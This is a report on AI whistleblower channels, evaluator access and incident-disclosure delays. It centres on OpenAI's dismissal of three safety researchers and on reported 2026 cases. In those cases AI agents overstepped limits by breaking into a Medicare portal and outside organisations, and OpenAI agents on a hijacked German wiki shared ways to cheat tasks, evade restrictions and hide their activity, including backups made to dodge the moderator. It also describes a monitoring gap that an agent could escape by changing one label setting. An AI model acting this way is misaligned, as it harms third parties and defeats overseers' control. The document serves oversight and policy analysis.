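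All three deny ever sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies leaking any to *The Information*. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI says the three broke "clear policies" on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI did not object to Wang's access to the email account in itself. According to the blogger thezvi, OpenAI said early on that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. It later described a "pattern of misconduct", in the words of The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, again without details.

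Korbak accepts that he used Signal, but says disappearing messages are a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. He and OpenAI disagree about whether the company's rules clearly forbade what he did, and whether it would have fired someone less outspoken for the same conduct. In their letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the researchers asked the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". The letter also recommended bringing in outside auditors and preserving people's ability to monitor models. An OpenAI research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.

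OpenAI has not published its investigation or identified the information it says the three mishandled, and they say it never explained this to them in writing. The public doesn't know who spoke to *The Information* or how accurate its story was, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called "confused". Some of the Signal messages may no longer exist. OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little. Even thezvi, who is critical of the company, acknowledges that legal and practical obstacles can make it hard for an employer to discuss why it fired someone. OpenAI might also be unable to describe a leaked design without confirming it.

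No lawsuit or official complaint by the three had become public by late November. If they sued, their strongest claim might rest on what they had said inside the company, because California law can protect complaints to managers as well as to the government. They would still have to show that they had complained about a violation of law or, as covered employees, about a catastrophic risk, and a disagreement over how much METR should see might not qualify as either.

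Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. Koch, of AIWI, and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then fired people for allegedly doing so. Neither Korbak nor Koch is neutral, and OpenAI would answer that it objected to how the three people it fired had handled information. But other employees can't tell which conversations are safe from what OpenAI has published, and a cautious person would probably avoid all of them. In April 2024, OpenAI had also fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

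### What evaluators may see and publish

Clear permission from the developer would remove most of this uncertainty. On 15 October, two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic announced that it had given METR "employee-like access". The company told its staff to share all but certain categories of information with METR. An Anthropic engineer who tells METR's team about a loosened safeguard is therefore probably doing what her employer asked, and she doesn't need a whistleblower law to justify it.

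Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, though Anthropic later became more flexible. Its terms with METR are much more generous than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms that go further than either.

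| | Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | OpenAI, METR and Redwood on Hugging Face, July–August 2026 | Proposal by Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six METR staff with company hardware, office space and roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk assessors | Six days on site | Continuous, with the same access as the developer's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
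| **Off limits** | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures | The model involved, and direct access to infrastructure data | Only what the developer gives a specific reason to refuse |
| **Redactions** | Narrowly defined; METR may dispute them in public without revealing what they hide | Anything not already public, except an agreed description of the scope and terms | Narrowly defined, and never because a finding is unfavourable |

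Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it is setting up three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. An evaluator described as "independent" may therefore still need the company's approval to publish, so it's worth checking which kind of agreement the evaluator signed.

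Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a server address or the main conclusion unless the evaluator explains how important the hidden material is. METR and Redwood explained this in their Hugging Face report. But METR left out some supporting context from a broader report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without marking each omission, according to Charnock and colleagues.

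Redaction rules don't cover what an evaluator should do if a developer ignores a serious finding. When METR first tested Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, in March 2026, the two had no published procedure for this. Anthropic still fixed one of the bugs within 24 hours, but a procedure matters most when a fix would be expensive or embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take their findings first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then take serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. In exceptional cases, such as an imminent threat to safety, the evaluator could send a government body a largely unredacted report.

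They concede that developers might be less willing to invite evaluators who could go to the government, and they doubt that this last step can be achieved while the arrangements remain voluntary. They also want individual evaluators to be free to blow the whistle, and recommend adding exceptions to the confidentiality agreement to allow it. Like the engineer, evaluators need those exceptions because the American immunity covers suspected violations of law and does not expressly override a contract.

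### Which secrets need protecting

Commercial confidentiality does get developers to share more. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic lets METR see much of this material and publish conclusions about it. If METR had to publish whatever it saw, Anthropic would presumably show it very little.

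But the law often directs insiders to people who lack the expertise to assess their evidence. The engineer can give her files in confidence to any local official in the United States to report a suspected violation, even if that official has never seen a training configuration. She would take a much greater risk by giving them to METR, whose staff read such files as part of their job.

The public also loses details that would let it check a finding or learn from it. METR found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. An agent could escape monitoring if someone changed a single setting that controlled the label. Engineers at another company can use that detail to look for the same flaw in their own systems, which would be much harder if they knew only that METR had found "a weakness in monitoring".

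Developers have a strong case for keeping some secrets from their rivals. A new model design may have been enormously expensive to develop, and a competitor could copy it from a short description. Secrecy can also serve safety. After the Astra story, Pachocki worried about starting a race to build models that people can't monitor, and a leaked design could speed up that race. Evaluators can leak secrets too, and experts often move between organisations. Greenblatt, for example, was Redwood's chief scientist, analysed OpenAI's logs as a contractor for METR and later joined METR's staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer they have assessed or one of its competitors.

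Theft is a danger as well. The Free Press Journal reports that police arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms a few weeks before the dismissals, though this comes from a single outlet. But careful inspection adds little to that danger. Evaluators can work on site, on the company's computers, and take no copies away. They can look at a sample of the training material, which is valuable to a thief mainly in bulk. A company's own security failures may put its secrets at much greater risk than inspection does. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems and gained administrator-level access to critical ones.

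The developers' case for secrecy is weakest for facts that neither a rival nor a thief could use. A competitor would gain almost nothing from learning that the engineer's company restarted a run four days after an escape, that it loosened its restrictions, or that nobody reviewed the decision. An office could publish these facts and withhold the configuration files, although the company might then guess who reported them.

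Some dangers, however, can't be separated from the secret. If a new architecture makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor, a safety expert needs to examine the architecture itself. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that this overlap causes many of the disputes between developers and evaluators. The expert could examine the design in private, but Anthropic's agreement with METR, the most generous that any developer has announced, specifically excludes model architectures.

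## How to check a report that must stay confidential

Suppose the engineer's lawyer sends California's Attorney General two pages describing the break-in and the restart, without her name or the configuration files. An official has to find out whether the account is true before the run ends, without letting the company work out who wrote it.

### From the first reading to the evidence

The official should first decide whether anyone could check the claim. No record could settle whether a company is "reckless", but if managers loosened the network restrictions four days after an agent got out, there should be an incident note, two versions of a configuration file and traces on the other company's server. A claim may be true even if the events would have left no records, but the office should know early that it will have to rely on what people say.

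In California, the agency that checks a report may not be the one that received it. The Attorney General must refer whistleblower hotline calls to the appropriate authority, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. During the initial review, both offices must keep the identities of the caller and the employer confidential. This is more protection than SB 53 itself provides, but an insider may want to ask what happens to her name afterward.

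The official also needs some assurance that an anonymous author works at the company. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes prototypes from a Harvard lab that let people prove where they work without giving their names. One generates a random grocery list, which the employee emails from her work account to her personal account and then uploads. The company's mail server signs every message automatically, so the software can confirm that the email came from a company address, and the unusual list shows that she sent it. Whoever runs the software presumably sees her address, so she has to trust them. Another prototype uses sites such as LinkedIn that have already verified a work email, and it hides the person's name. It also works for former employees who verified their address before leaving. But these tools prove only employment, so a receptionist could pass the same test as an engineer.

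The official can then send questions through an anonymous inbox, if the office has one, or through the engineer's lawyer. He should ask whether she saw the change herself, read about it or heard about it, and what record would prove it. He should also ask what innocent explanation the company might give and which details would identify her. She would have to admit that managers may have added another safeguard that the files don't show. That admission weakens her case a little, but it gives the official more reason to believe the rest of her report.

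He should start with documents he can get without contacting the developer. The company's published safety framework may say whether a review was required before the restart. The other company may be able to find the intrusion in its own logs, as Hugging Face did in July. Those logs would be evidence independent of the engineer, and they would give the office a reason to investigate that doesn't involve an insider. But the other company might complain to the developer straight away, and managers might then alter their records, so the office should be ready to order the developer to preserve them.

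If the developer won't cooperate, the Attorney General can issue a subpoena. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced one at the end of September, as part of the formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The state said OpenAI's answers contained little new information.

### Questions that give the reporter away

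The official eventually has to question the developer, and his questions can reveal who made the report. Suppose he asks, "Why did you loosen the restriction on outgoing connections four days after the agent escaped?" Only someone who had seen both versions of the file, or talked to someone who had, would know to ask that. About a dozen people can open both versions, and the company's access log might show that only two of them did so that week.

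He could instead ask the company to list every training run this year in which an agent reached a computer outside the company's control, and to say what it changed before training resumed and who approved the change. This request covers the restart without singling it out. He could also send it to several developers, which would take little extra work and might turn up other incidents.

The official can also use a broad question to test the company's honesty, because he already knows part of the answer. If the company leaves the break-in off its list, it is either hiding the incident or keeping poor records. He can't challenge the omission right away without revealing what he knows, but he can once the other company's logs confirm the break-in.

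Broad questions take longer to answer and leave more room for evasion, which matters when a training run has six weeks left. They may also be harder to ask in Europe, because a formal request for information under the AI Act must state its purpose and specify what the office wants. Timing can also give a reporter away, if a question arrives two days after she opened the files. The official should get her consent before using a detail that could identify her. She may accept the risk if she thinks the danger is urgent.

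### How much one report should count

The official can use simple arithmetic to decide how much to believe a report. Suppose, for illustration, that before any report arrives he sees a 20% chance that the company is running unsafe training of this kind, or odds of 1 to 4. He judges that a report as detailed as the engineer's is eight times as likely to arrive if the practice is real as if it isn't, because someone making it up would struggle to get so many details right. Multiplying the odds by eight gives 8 to 4, or a 67% chance. A second independent report of equal strength would multiply the odds by eight again, to 16 to 1, or 94%.

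Suppose a colleague removes the dates, the file names and the description of the restriction before the official sees the first report. What remains could have come from almost any unhappy employee, so it is only twice as likely to arrive if the practice is real as if it isn't. The odds that the practice is real become 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

| What the official has | Odds that the practice is real | Probability |
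|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One report without identifying details | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| One detailed report | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| A detailed report and a second that repeats it | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Two independent detailed reports | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A second report that repeats the first adds no evidence. If the engineer tells a friend at work what she saw and the friend writes in, the official has heard one observation twice. Many second reports are only partly independent of the first. For example, two people who read the same incident note can both confirm that it exists, but if the note is wrong, both of them are wrong. The official might then only double the odds, which would bring him to 80%.

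An office should check whether a report is credible before removing the confidential details, much as NASA's analysts can phone a pilot before they destroy the record of the pilot's name. A few people could read the full text and tell their colleagues only whether it is credible. The colleagues would have to trust that judgement, as readers of a redacted evaluation do.

A 33% probability justifies sending a broad question, which takes little effort, but probably doesn't justify asking a court to halt a training run. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. An official who began at 5% would reach only 30% after one detailed report and 77% after two. Nobody can measure these numbers precisely, but people who write them down have to say why they believe a report and whether the second source is independent.

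Several reports can also be weaker evidence than they seem even when nobody has copied anyone else. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a potential abuser with several potential victims. When the punishment for a convicted abuser is very large, each victim becomes more willing to report if she expects the others to report. Her decision then depends partly on what she expects them to do and less on what happened to her. In the worst case, the authority learns almost nothing from the reports. The paper suggests a smaller punishment as one remedy. The model concerns separate offences against separate people, so it doesn't fit a dozen engineers who can all see the same file. But if two engineers agree to report together because it feels safer, the official should not treat their reports as independent.

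### Why an office should not react too predictably

An office can expose a reporter by acting on her report. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an authority, a person who may be misbehaving and a potential whistleblower whom that person can punish. The authority cannot verify the whistleblower's report. If it intervenes whenever she reports and only then, every intervention reveals that she reported. The wrongdoer can then threaten to punish her after any intervention, so she stays silent and the authority learns nothing.

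Their answer is to make interventions depend less closely on reports. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an office inspects 60% of the companies it receives a report about and 30% of the others. If a company thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has reported it, an inspection should raise that estimate to only 18%. The threat of punishment also deters a potential reporter less, because inspectors might come, and the company might blame her, even if she says nothing.

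This protection requires many extra inspections. If ten of 100 companies had been reported, the office would inspect 33 companies, including 27 that nobody had reported, and would ignore four of the ten reports. Ignoring a credible warning about a training run in progress would be hard to defend, even if it helped protect future reporters. The office could avoid this by inspecting after every report and still routinely inspecting 30% of the other companies. An inspected company should then put the chance that someone had reported it at 27%, so it would still have plenty of doubt about whether anyone had.

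No state office has the staff to inspect AI developers this often, but asking questions takes less staff time. Large frontier developers already send Cal OES regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. If the office replied to each summary with a standard set of questions about escapes and loosened safeguards, a question prompted by an insider would look like all the others.

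### Holding a report until another one matches

Some insiders will report only if they know they aren't alone. Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, propose that a trusted intermediary hold an accusation, without showing it to any authority, until it receives a set number of others against the same person. The intermediary would then forward them all together. *Information Escrows* is mainly about sexual harassment at universities, but it also suggests using the scheme for whistleblowers in companies and government.

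The authority will see an accusation only alongside another, so each accuser has less to fear. Accusers don't know whether anyone has come forward before them, so the second can't be copying the first unless the two have colluded. If both describe the same unusual detail, the authority has strong evidence. In the invented example, a match of this kind would raise the official's confidence from 67% to 94%.

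The drawback of escrow is that some accusations are never matched and so stay undisclosed, including some from people who would otherwise have gone straight to the authorities. Ayres and Unkovic would therefore let depositors report on their own at any time. They think escrow works best where wrongdoing is underreported and more than one person is likely to know about it.

Eleven other people can open the engineer's two files. If each has a 5% chance of making a matching deposit before the run ends, the chance that at least one does is 43%, so her warning would probably still be in escrow when the run ended. Escrow makes more sense for a practice that goes on for years, or for an insider who would otherwise say nothing.

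At least one service offers tech workers something close to this. Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, describes its online "Safe" as a form of information escrow for insiders, with AI as a particular interest. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that Psst received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year, including submissions by 55 employees to a test version of the Safe. Psst also gives free legal advice and, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *Psst.org* page, can speed up urgent cases.

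However, the Safe has relied on people more than the word "escrow" suggests. Psst's employees were matching reports by hand in August 2025, according to *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025). Psst tells depositors on its website to answer some questions so that its legal team can decide whether to decrypt what they sent. Its co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that she wanted a system in which "even I don't see it unless there's a match".

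The Harvard lab has built a prototype of such a system. It encrypts a report on the insider's own device, splits it into fragments and stores them on servers run by different organisations. The servers release the fragments only when enough reports name the same company and the same type of issue, and only the intended recipient can decrypt the reports. Neither Psst nor the lab says clearly whether the Safe now uses the prototype for real deposits, so an insider should ask who can read her report and when.

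Automatic matching can pair reports about different problems. Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* gives "AI safety" as an example of an issue type. Two people at a large developer could both choose that label with different problems in mind. A lawyer would have reason to compare their reports, but the match would not corroborate either one. Jones notes that tech companies increasingly divide up information internally. Fewer people then know any one fact, which makes true matches rarer, although a lawyer might be able to piece together a story that no single employee could tell.

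### Whether the offices have the skill

An official who can't read a configuration file won't know whether the engineer has found a serious change or a trivial one. Ganz and Koch wrote in late 2025 that California's expertise in AI "barely exists". They argue that the office must be able to understand and test a report that a model has escaped its developer's control, and work out what to do.

California's Attorney General has been trying to build that ability. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reports that his office planned to hire "investigative technologists" as well as the AI expert. In February 2026 he told Reuters that the office was developing an AI oversight and accountability programme (Moise, 2026, *Procurorul general al Californiei investighează xAI și anunță un program de responsabilizare*). The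 office does not appear to have announced that it filled the expert's post.

The law doesn't require California's Department of Justice to recruit or train AI specialists. California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69* (2025) describes a bill that would have required this, along with an AI programme and annual reports to the legislature from 2027. Two committees passed the bill with no votes against, but the appropriations committee held it back on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB69* (2025).

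The lawsuit against OpenAI, announced in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), is the best evidence that the office can handle a technical case. But Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had all published accounts of the attack by then. Working from those accounts is much easier than judging an insider's two files without anyone else's analysis, so we can infer little from the lawsuit about how the office would handle the engineer's report.

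An office without enough specialists could hire them from outside. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that should make this easier, one setting up a framework for independent audits of AI systems and the other creating a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But evaluators sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose bill created the registry, calls this a possible conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Before showing an outside expert the engineer's report, the office should ask whether her employer is one of the expert's clients. It should also bind the expert to secrecy, because each additional reader could reveal the engineer's identity.

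LawAI recommends that Cal OES and the Attorney General work closely together, since both need the same scarce skills. One shared team of specialists would probably serve insiders better than two weak ones. New York's new AI unit will need these skills too.

### Why trust a channel whose cases are secret?

A reporter with an inbox like the one the EU AI Office provides can judge whether anyone is working on her report. The public has no such access, but an office could publish figures about its work without describing individual cases.

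| Figure | What the public would learn | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received from insiders and from developers | Whether people use the channel | A rise could mean more danger or more trust |
| Typical time to first action | How quickly the office moves | The office might count an automatic reply as an action |
| Share investigated | How many reports lead to real work | A low share may reflect narrow legal powers |
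| Outcomes, including "no power to act" | Whether reporting achieves anything | A company may fix a fault before the office can take credit |

The number of reports is the easiest of these to publish and the least informative. Psst's figures show that insiders will use a new service, but not what happened to their concerns. Outcomes would be the most useful, especially to legislators. If an office closed half of its credible reports because the practice was dangerous but legal, that would be a strong argument for changing the law.

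Of the three jurisdictions, only California has a firm plan to publish anything about insider reports. The Attorney General's annual summaries start in 2027, but SB 53 doesn't specify which figures they must include. If the first summary lists two reports, readers won't know whether only two people wrote in or 50 did and 48 reports are waiting for review. The Attorney General could solve this by also giving the number received. The AI Office hasn't announced a date for publishing figures on its cases.

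Because the reports stay secret, nobody outside the office could check these numbers against them. The state auditor, or someone else with a duty of secrecy, could read a random sample of closed files and publish only whether staff had followed the office's procedures. That finding would be better evidence than the office's own account of its work.

Published counts of reports can still help identify the people who made them if the numbers are small. In January 2026 LawAI found that OpenAI was the only publicly known large frontier developer. OpenAI would have known from a table listing "one report about a large frontier developer" that one of its own staff had gone to the state. More companies have probably qualified since then, but still few enough for each to guess whether a report came from its staff. Frequent updates make guessing easier. If the total rises from three to four between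 March and June, a company that had an incident in April will suspect its own staff.

Offices can reduce this risk by publishing once a year, merging categories and giving ranges such as "fewer than ten". They must also prevent readers from working out a hidden figure by subtracting the others from the total. But readers learn little from "fewer than ten" about how well an office works. An office that received only four reports could still publish that it answered all four within a week, without disclosing their subjects.

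## How long reports take, and when confidentiality should end

The engineer's training run has six weeks left, so an office that needs two months to check her report will finish after the run has ended. Delay can occur at four stages: between the event and its discovery, between discovery and a report, between the report and the first action, and between that action and public knowledge. Confidentiality has little effect on the first delay, because nobody yet knows of anything to keep confidential, but it can extend the last one so long that the public never finds out.

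### The Medicare portal

The best-documented case of 2026 happened in Australia. On 18 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts, which the Australian government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after searching through billions of agent runs. The Hugging Face attack had prompted the search, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). On 10 September the team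 emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address where the public can report security flaws.

The email arrived at 2.42am on a Thursday. Staff saw it on Friday afternoon, during their daily check of the inbox, and began testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach at the United Nations about eight days later.

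Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken 84 days to tell his government (Tom's Hardware, *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). That figure is based on the American date of the breach and the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone the gap was 83 days, which barely weakens his complaint.

More than half of that time passed before OpenAI knew anything had happened. The flaw stayed open for at least 34 more days after OpenAI discovered it, and an attacker would have needed no account or password to use it. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent reached patient records, but that didn't rule out someone else finding the same flaw.

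Services Australia wanted some secrecy too. Its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, wrote on 18 September that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement. The portal was already offline by then, so a few more days of silence probably did the public little harm. But the secrecy may have deprived the government of some expertise, because its own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

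### The German wiki and Anthropic's breaches

Earlier that spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers, and used it as a message board. They shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express.

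Willison's timeline starts on 24 May, when the agents began posting. A human moderator noticed and started cleaning up on 2 June. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When they saw that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst of edits on 1 and 2 July.

It is unclear when OpenAI found out. According to tbreak, the researchers who later exposed the episode say that the wiki received visits from OpenAI internet addresses on 21 June. Willison presumes that the company shut the agents down the next day. If so, OpenAI acted within a month and then kept quiet for ten weeks. But an employee could have visited the site without understanding what was happening, and Reuters' sources said in early September only that OpenAI officials had learned of it "weeks ago".

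The researchers came across the activity in late August while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents, and the public found out when they published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI then confirmed its role and said it had treated the episode as misalignment (a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend) rather than as a security incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits none of the categories for which the EU's code of practice sets a reporting deadline. LB.ua's *Агенти OpenAI захопили німецький вікіфорум і тижнями приховували цей інцидент* (2026), summarising a Euronews story, says the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI and opened an inquiry, but doesn't say whether the report came before the researchers' findings.

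Anthropic was also slow. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. The earliest breach became public 91 to 120 days after it happened, depending on the day in April. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Meta and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also reported incidents months late.

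| | Medicare portal | German wiki | Anthropic's breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Event to discovery** | Up to 54 days | 28 days if OpenAI noticed on 21 June, otherwise longer | Not established |
| **Discovery to report** | At least 29 days | Not established | Not established |
| **Report to first action** | 5 days until the portal went offline | OpenAI may have stopped the agents before reporting to anyone | Not established |
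| **Action to public knowledge** | About 8 days | About 74 days if OpenAI stopped the agents on 22 June | Not established |
| **Event to public knowledge** | About 96 days | 103 days | 91 to 120 days |

The three totals are similar partly because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted companies and outsiders to search for incidents. Without it, some of these incidents might still be secret. One of the cases OpenAI published in September dated from October 2025, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, so it took about 11 months to come out. These figures exclude incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the true average delay is probably longer.

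### Which delays a better channel could have shortened

A better channel would not have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare breach sooner, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to report. Only closer monitoring of the agents would have shortened those 54 days.

People at OpenAI did know during the next 29 days, so a duty to tell the victim within a day or two would have removed most of that delay. An employee who had seen the security team's record in August could also have written to the same public inbox. But Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, said the inbox attracted hoaxes, and an anonymous message about a rogue AI agent might well have looked like one.

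Services Australia could have saved a few days with an address reserved for AI developers and staffed at weekends. Altogether, a faster route might have cut the total from about 96 days to about 65. That would be worthwhile, but most of the remaining days passed before OpenAI noticed its own agent.

The first person to notice the strange posts on the German wiki was an outsider, the site's moderator, who saw them nine days after the first ones appeared and deleted them as spam. About half of the agents used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", so he might have known to contact OpenAI if it had offered website owners a way to report its agents. Almost all accounts of reporting channels, including the laws in California and Europe, focus on people inside the companies. The people whose computers the agents reach may see the problem sooner, and they don't have to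 fear retaliation from an employer.

Confidentiality explains little of the delay in either case. The wiki posts were on the open internet the whole time. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". His remark suggests that OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more, although waiting also suited the company, which was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack. Koch and his co-authors quote Sam Altman's response to criticism of the delays: "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

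OpenAI has since set targets for publishing reports. Under the framework it published on 16 September, any employee can flag a case, and investigators sort the cases by how much work they need. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable. Tom's Hardware reports that this "slow track" takes every case that affects a third party, with a promise of an initial notice "as soon as possible". OpenAI therefore has no target for how quickly it reports an agent that breaks into a government website, though it has one for an agent that hides a mistake from a user.

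There may be a good reason for that, since OpenAI should not publicize a security flaw in someone else's website before the owner can fix it. But that reason no longer applies once the flaw is fixed. The framework would be stronger if it set a date for telling the victim and another for telling the public.

No law requires AI developers to tell the public when a model escapes. SB 53's deadlines apply to reports to the state, and the reports that the EU's code requires go to authorities. KQED contrasts this with California's requirement that hacked companies disclose data breaches.

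### Europe's deadlines for answering a report

The EU Whistleblower Directive requires authorities that receive an insider's report to acknowledge it within seven days, unless the reporter asks them not to or the acknowledgement could expose her. They must give her feedback within three months, or six in justified cases.

In its feedback, the authority must tell the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do, and why. It can meet the deadline just by saying that it intends to open an investigation. It must also tell her the final outcome, but the directive sets no date for that. An authority that receives a large number of reports may deal with the most serious first, which should help someone reporting a dangerous training run if the staff recognise the danger.

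These deadlines don't bind the AI Office, because the directive tells EU countries to impose them on their national authorities and the office is part of the European Commission. AIWI says the office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that bind national bodies, and was the first EU-level body to do so. The office also set its own deadlines for acknowledging reports and giving feedback.

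If the AI Office missed its deadline, a reporter could complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies. But only EU citizens and residents can do that, which would probably exclude the engineer in California. The binding deadlines could apply if the AI Office passed a report to a national authority. Blueprint for Free Speech expects it to pass on reports about less powerful systems, whereas reports about frontier models should stay in Brussels.

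Even if the AI Office keeps its promise, three months is too long for the engineer, because her company will finish the run about seven weeks before the feedback is due. She should say in her first message when the run ends, so that the staff who read it know how long they have.

### When a European reporter may go public

The directive limits secrecy by letting a reporter go public without losing her protection if an authority has taken no appropriate action within the three or six months. The authority therefore knows that inaction won't keep the matter secret indefinitely.

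She will have to judge whether the authority's action was "appropriate". The directive's preamble links appropriateness to the authority's duty to check the allegations and end any breach, so a letter promising to investigate might not be enough. But if she is wrong, she could lose her protection after she has spoken. She should keep the authority's messages and ask a lawyer before acting on them.

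The rule on going public is also unclear for reports to the AI Office. The directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as people who report to national authorities, which suggests that they may go public after the same wait. But the rule refers to the deadlines for national authorities, which don't bind the AI Office, so a company might argue that no deadline had passed. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave people who report to the AI Office worse off, but relying on this would be risky for the reporter.

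She doesn't have to wait if she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent or that the authority is unlikely to deal with it effectively. The directive's examples are emergencies, a risk of irreversible damage, a chance that someone will destroy evidence, and an authority colluding with the company.

A European colleague of the engineer's could reasonably argue that a training run due to end in six weeks is urgent. It is less clear whether the run poses an "imminent" danger, because the danger may come from what the finished model does months later. The chance to prevent harm can end well before the harm occurs, and the directive's examples don't clearly cover that situation.

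### How long retaliation cases take in the United States

An American who loses her job over a report may also have to wait for the US Department of Labor to investigate her retaliation complaint. The department investigates these complaints under more than 20 federal laws, including the one that protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send AI workers' complaints to the department too.

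Most of these laws give the department 30, 60 or 90 days to investigate. In August 2020 its inspector general reported that investigations were taking 279 days on average, about three to nine times the legal limit. Complaints had risen sharply during the pandemic while the number of investigators had fallen, so the figure may overstate the normal delay. But the problem predated the pandemic. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned the reliability of the department's data on how long cases took.

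The department faces no penalty when it misses a deadline, but some of the laws let the employee take her case to federal court if the department has made no final decision after 180 days. Grassley's bill would do the same. She still has to live without a salary for half a year and then pay for a lawsuit.

These cases concern the reporter's job, not the danger she reported, but they affect how many dangers people report, because an engineer deciding whether to come forward will want to know how long she might be out of work. They also suggest that a deadline does little when an office faces no consequences for missing it.

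### How software security uses publication deadlines

People who find security flaws in software have faced a similar problem for decades. If they publish a flaw at once, criminals can use it before the software's maker fixes it, but if they tell only the maker, the maker may do nothing. Many researchers now report the flaw privately and set a date for publishing it.

Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, has the best-known rules:

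- The maker has 90 days to fix the flaw. If it doesn't, Project Zero publishes the details anyway.
- If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the maker has seven days instead of 90.
- A maker that has nearly finished can ask for 14 extra days, or three for a flaw that attackers are using.

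The team applies the same rules to Google's own products. Since July 2025 it has also been trying out an early notice, which it publishes about a week after reporting a flaw. The notice lists the maker, the product, the date of the report and the date when the 90 days end. It contains no technical details that would help an attacker.

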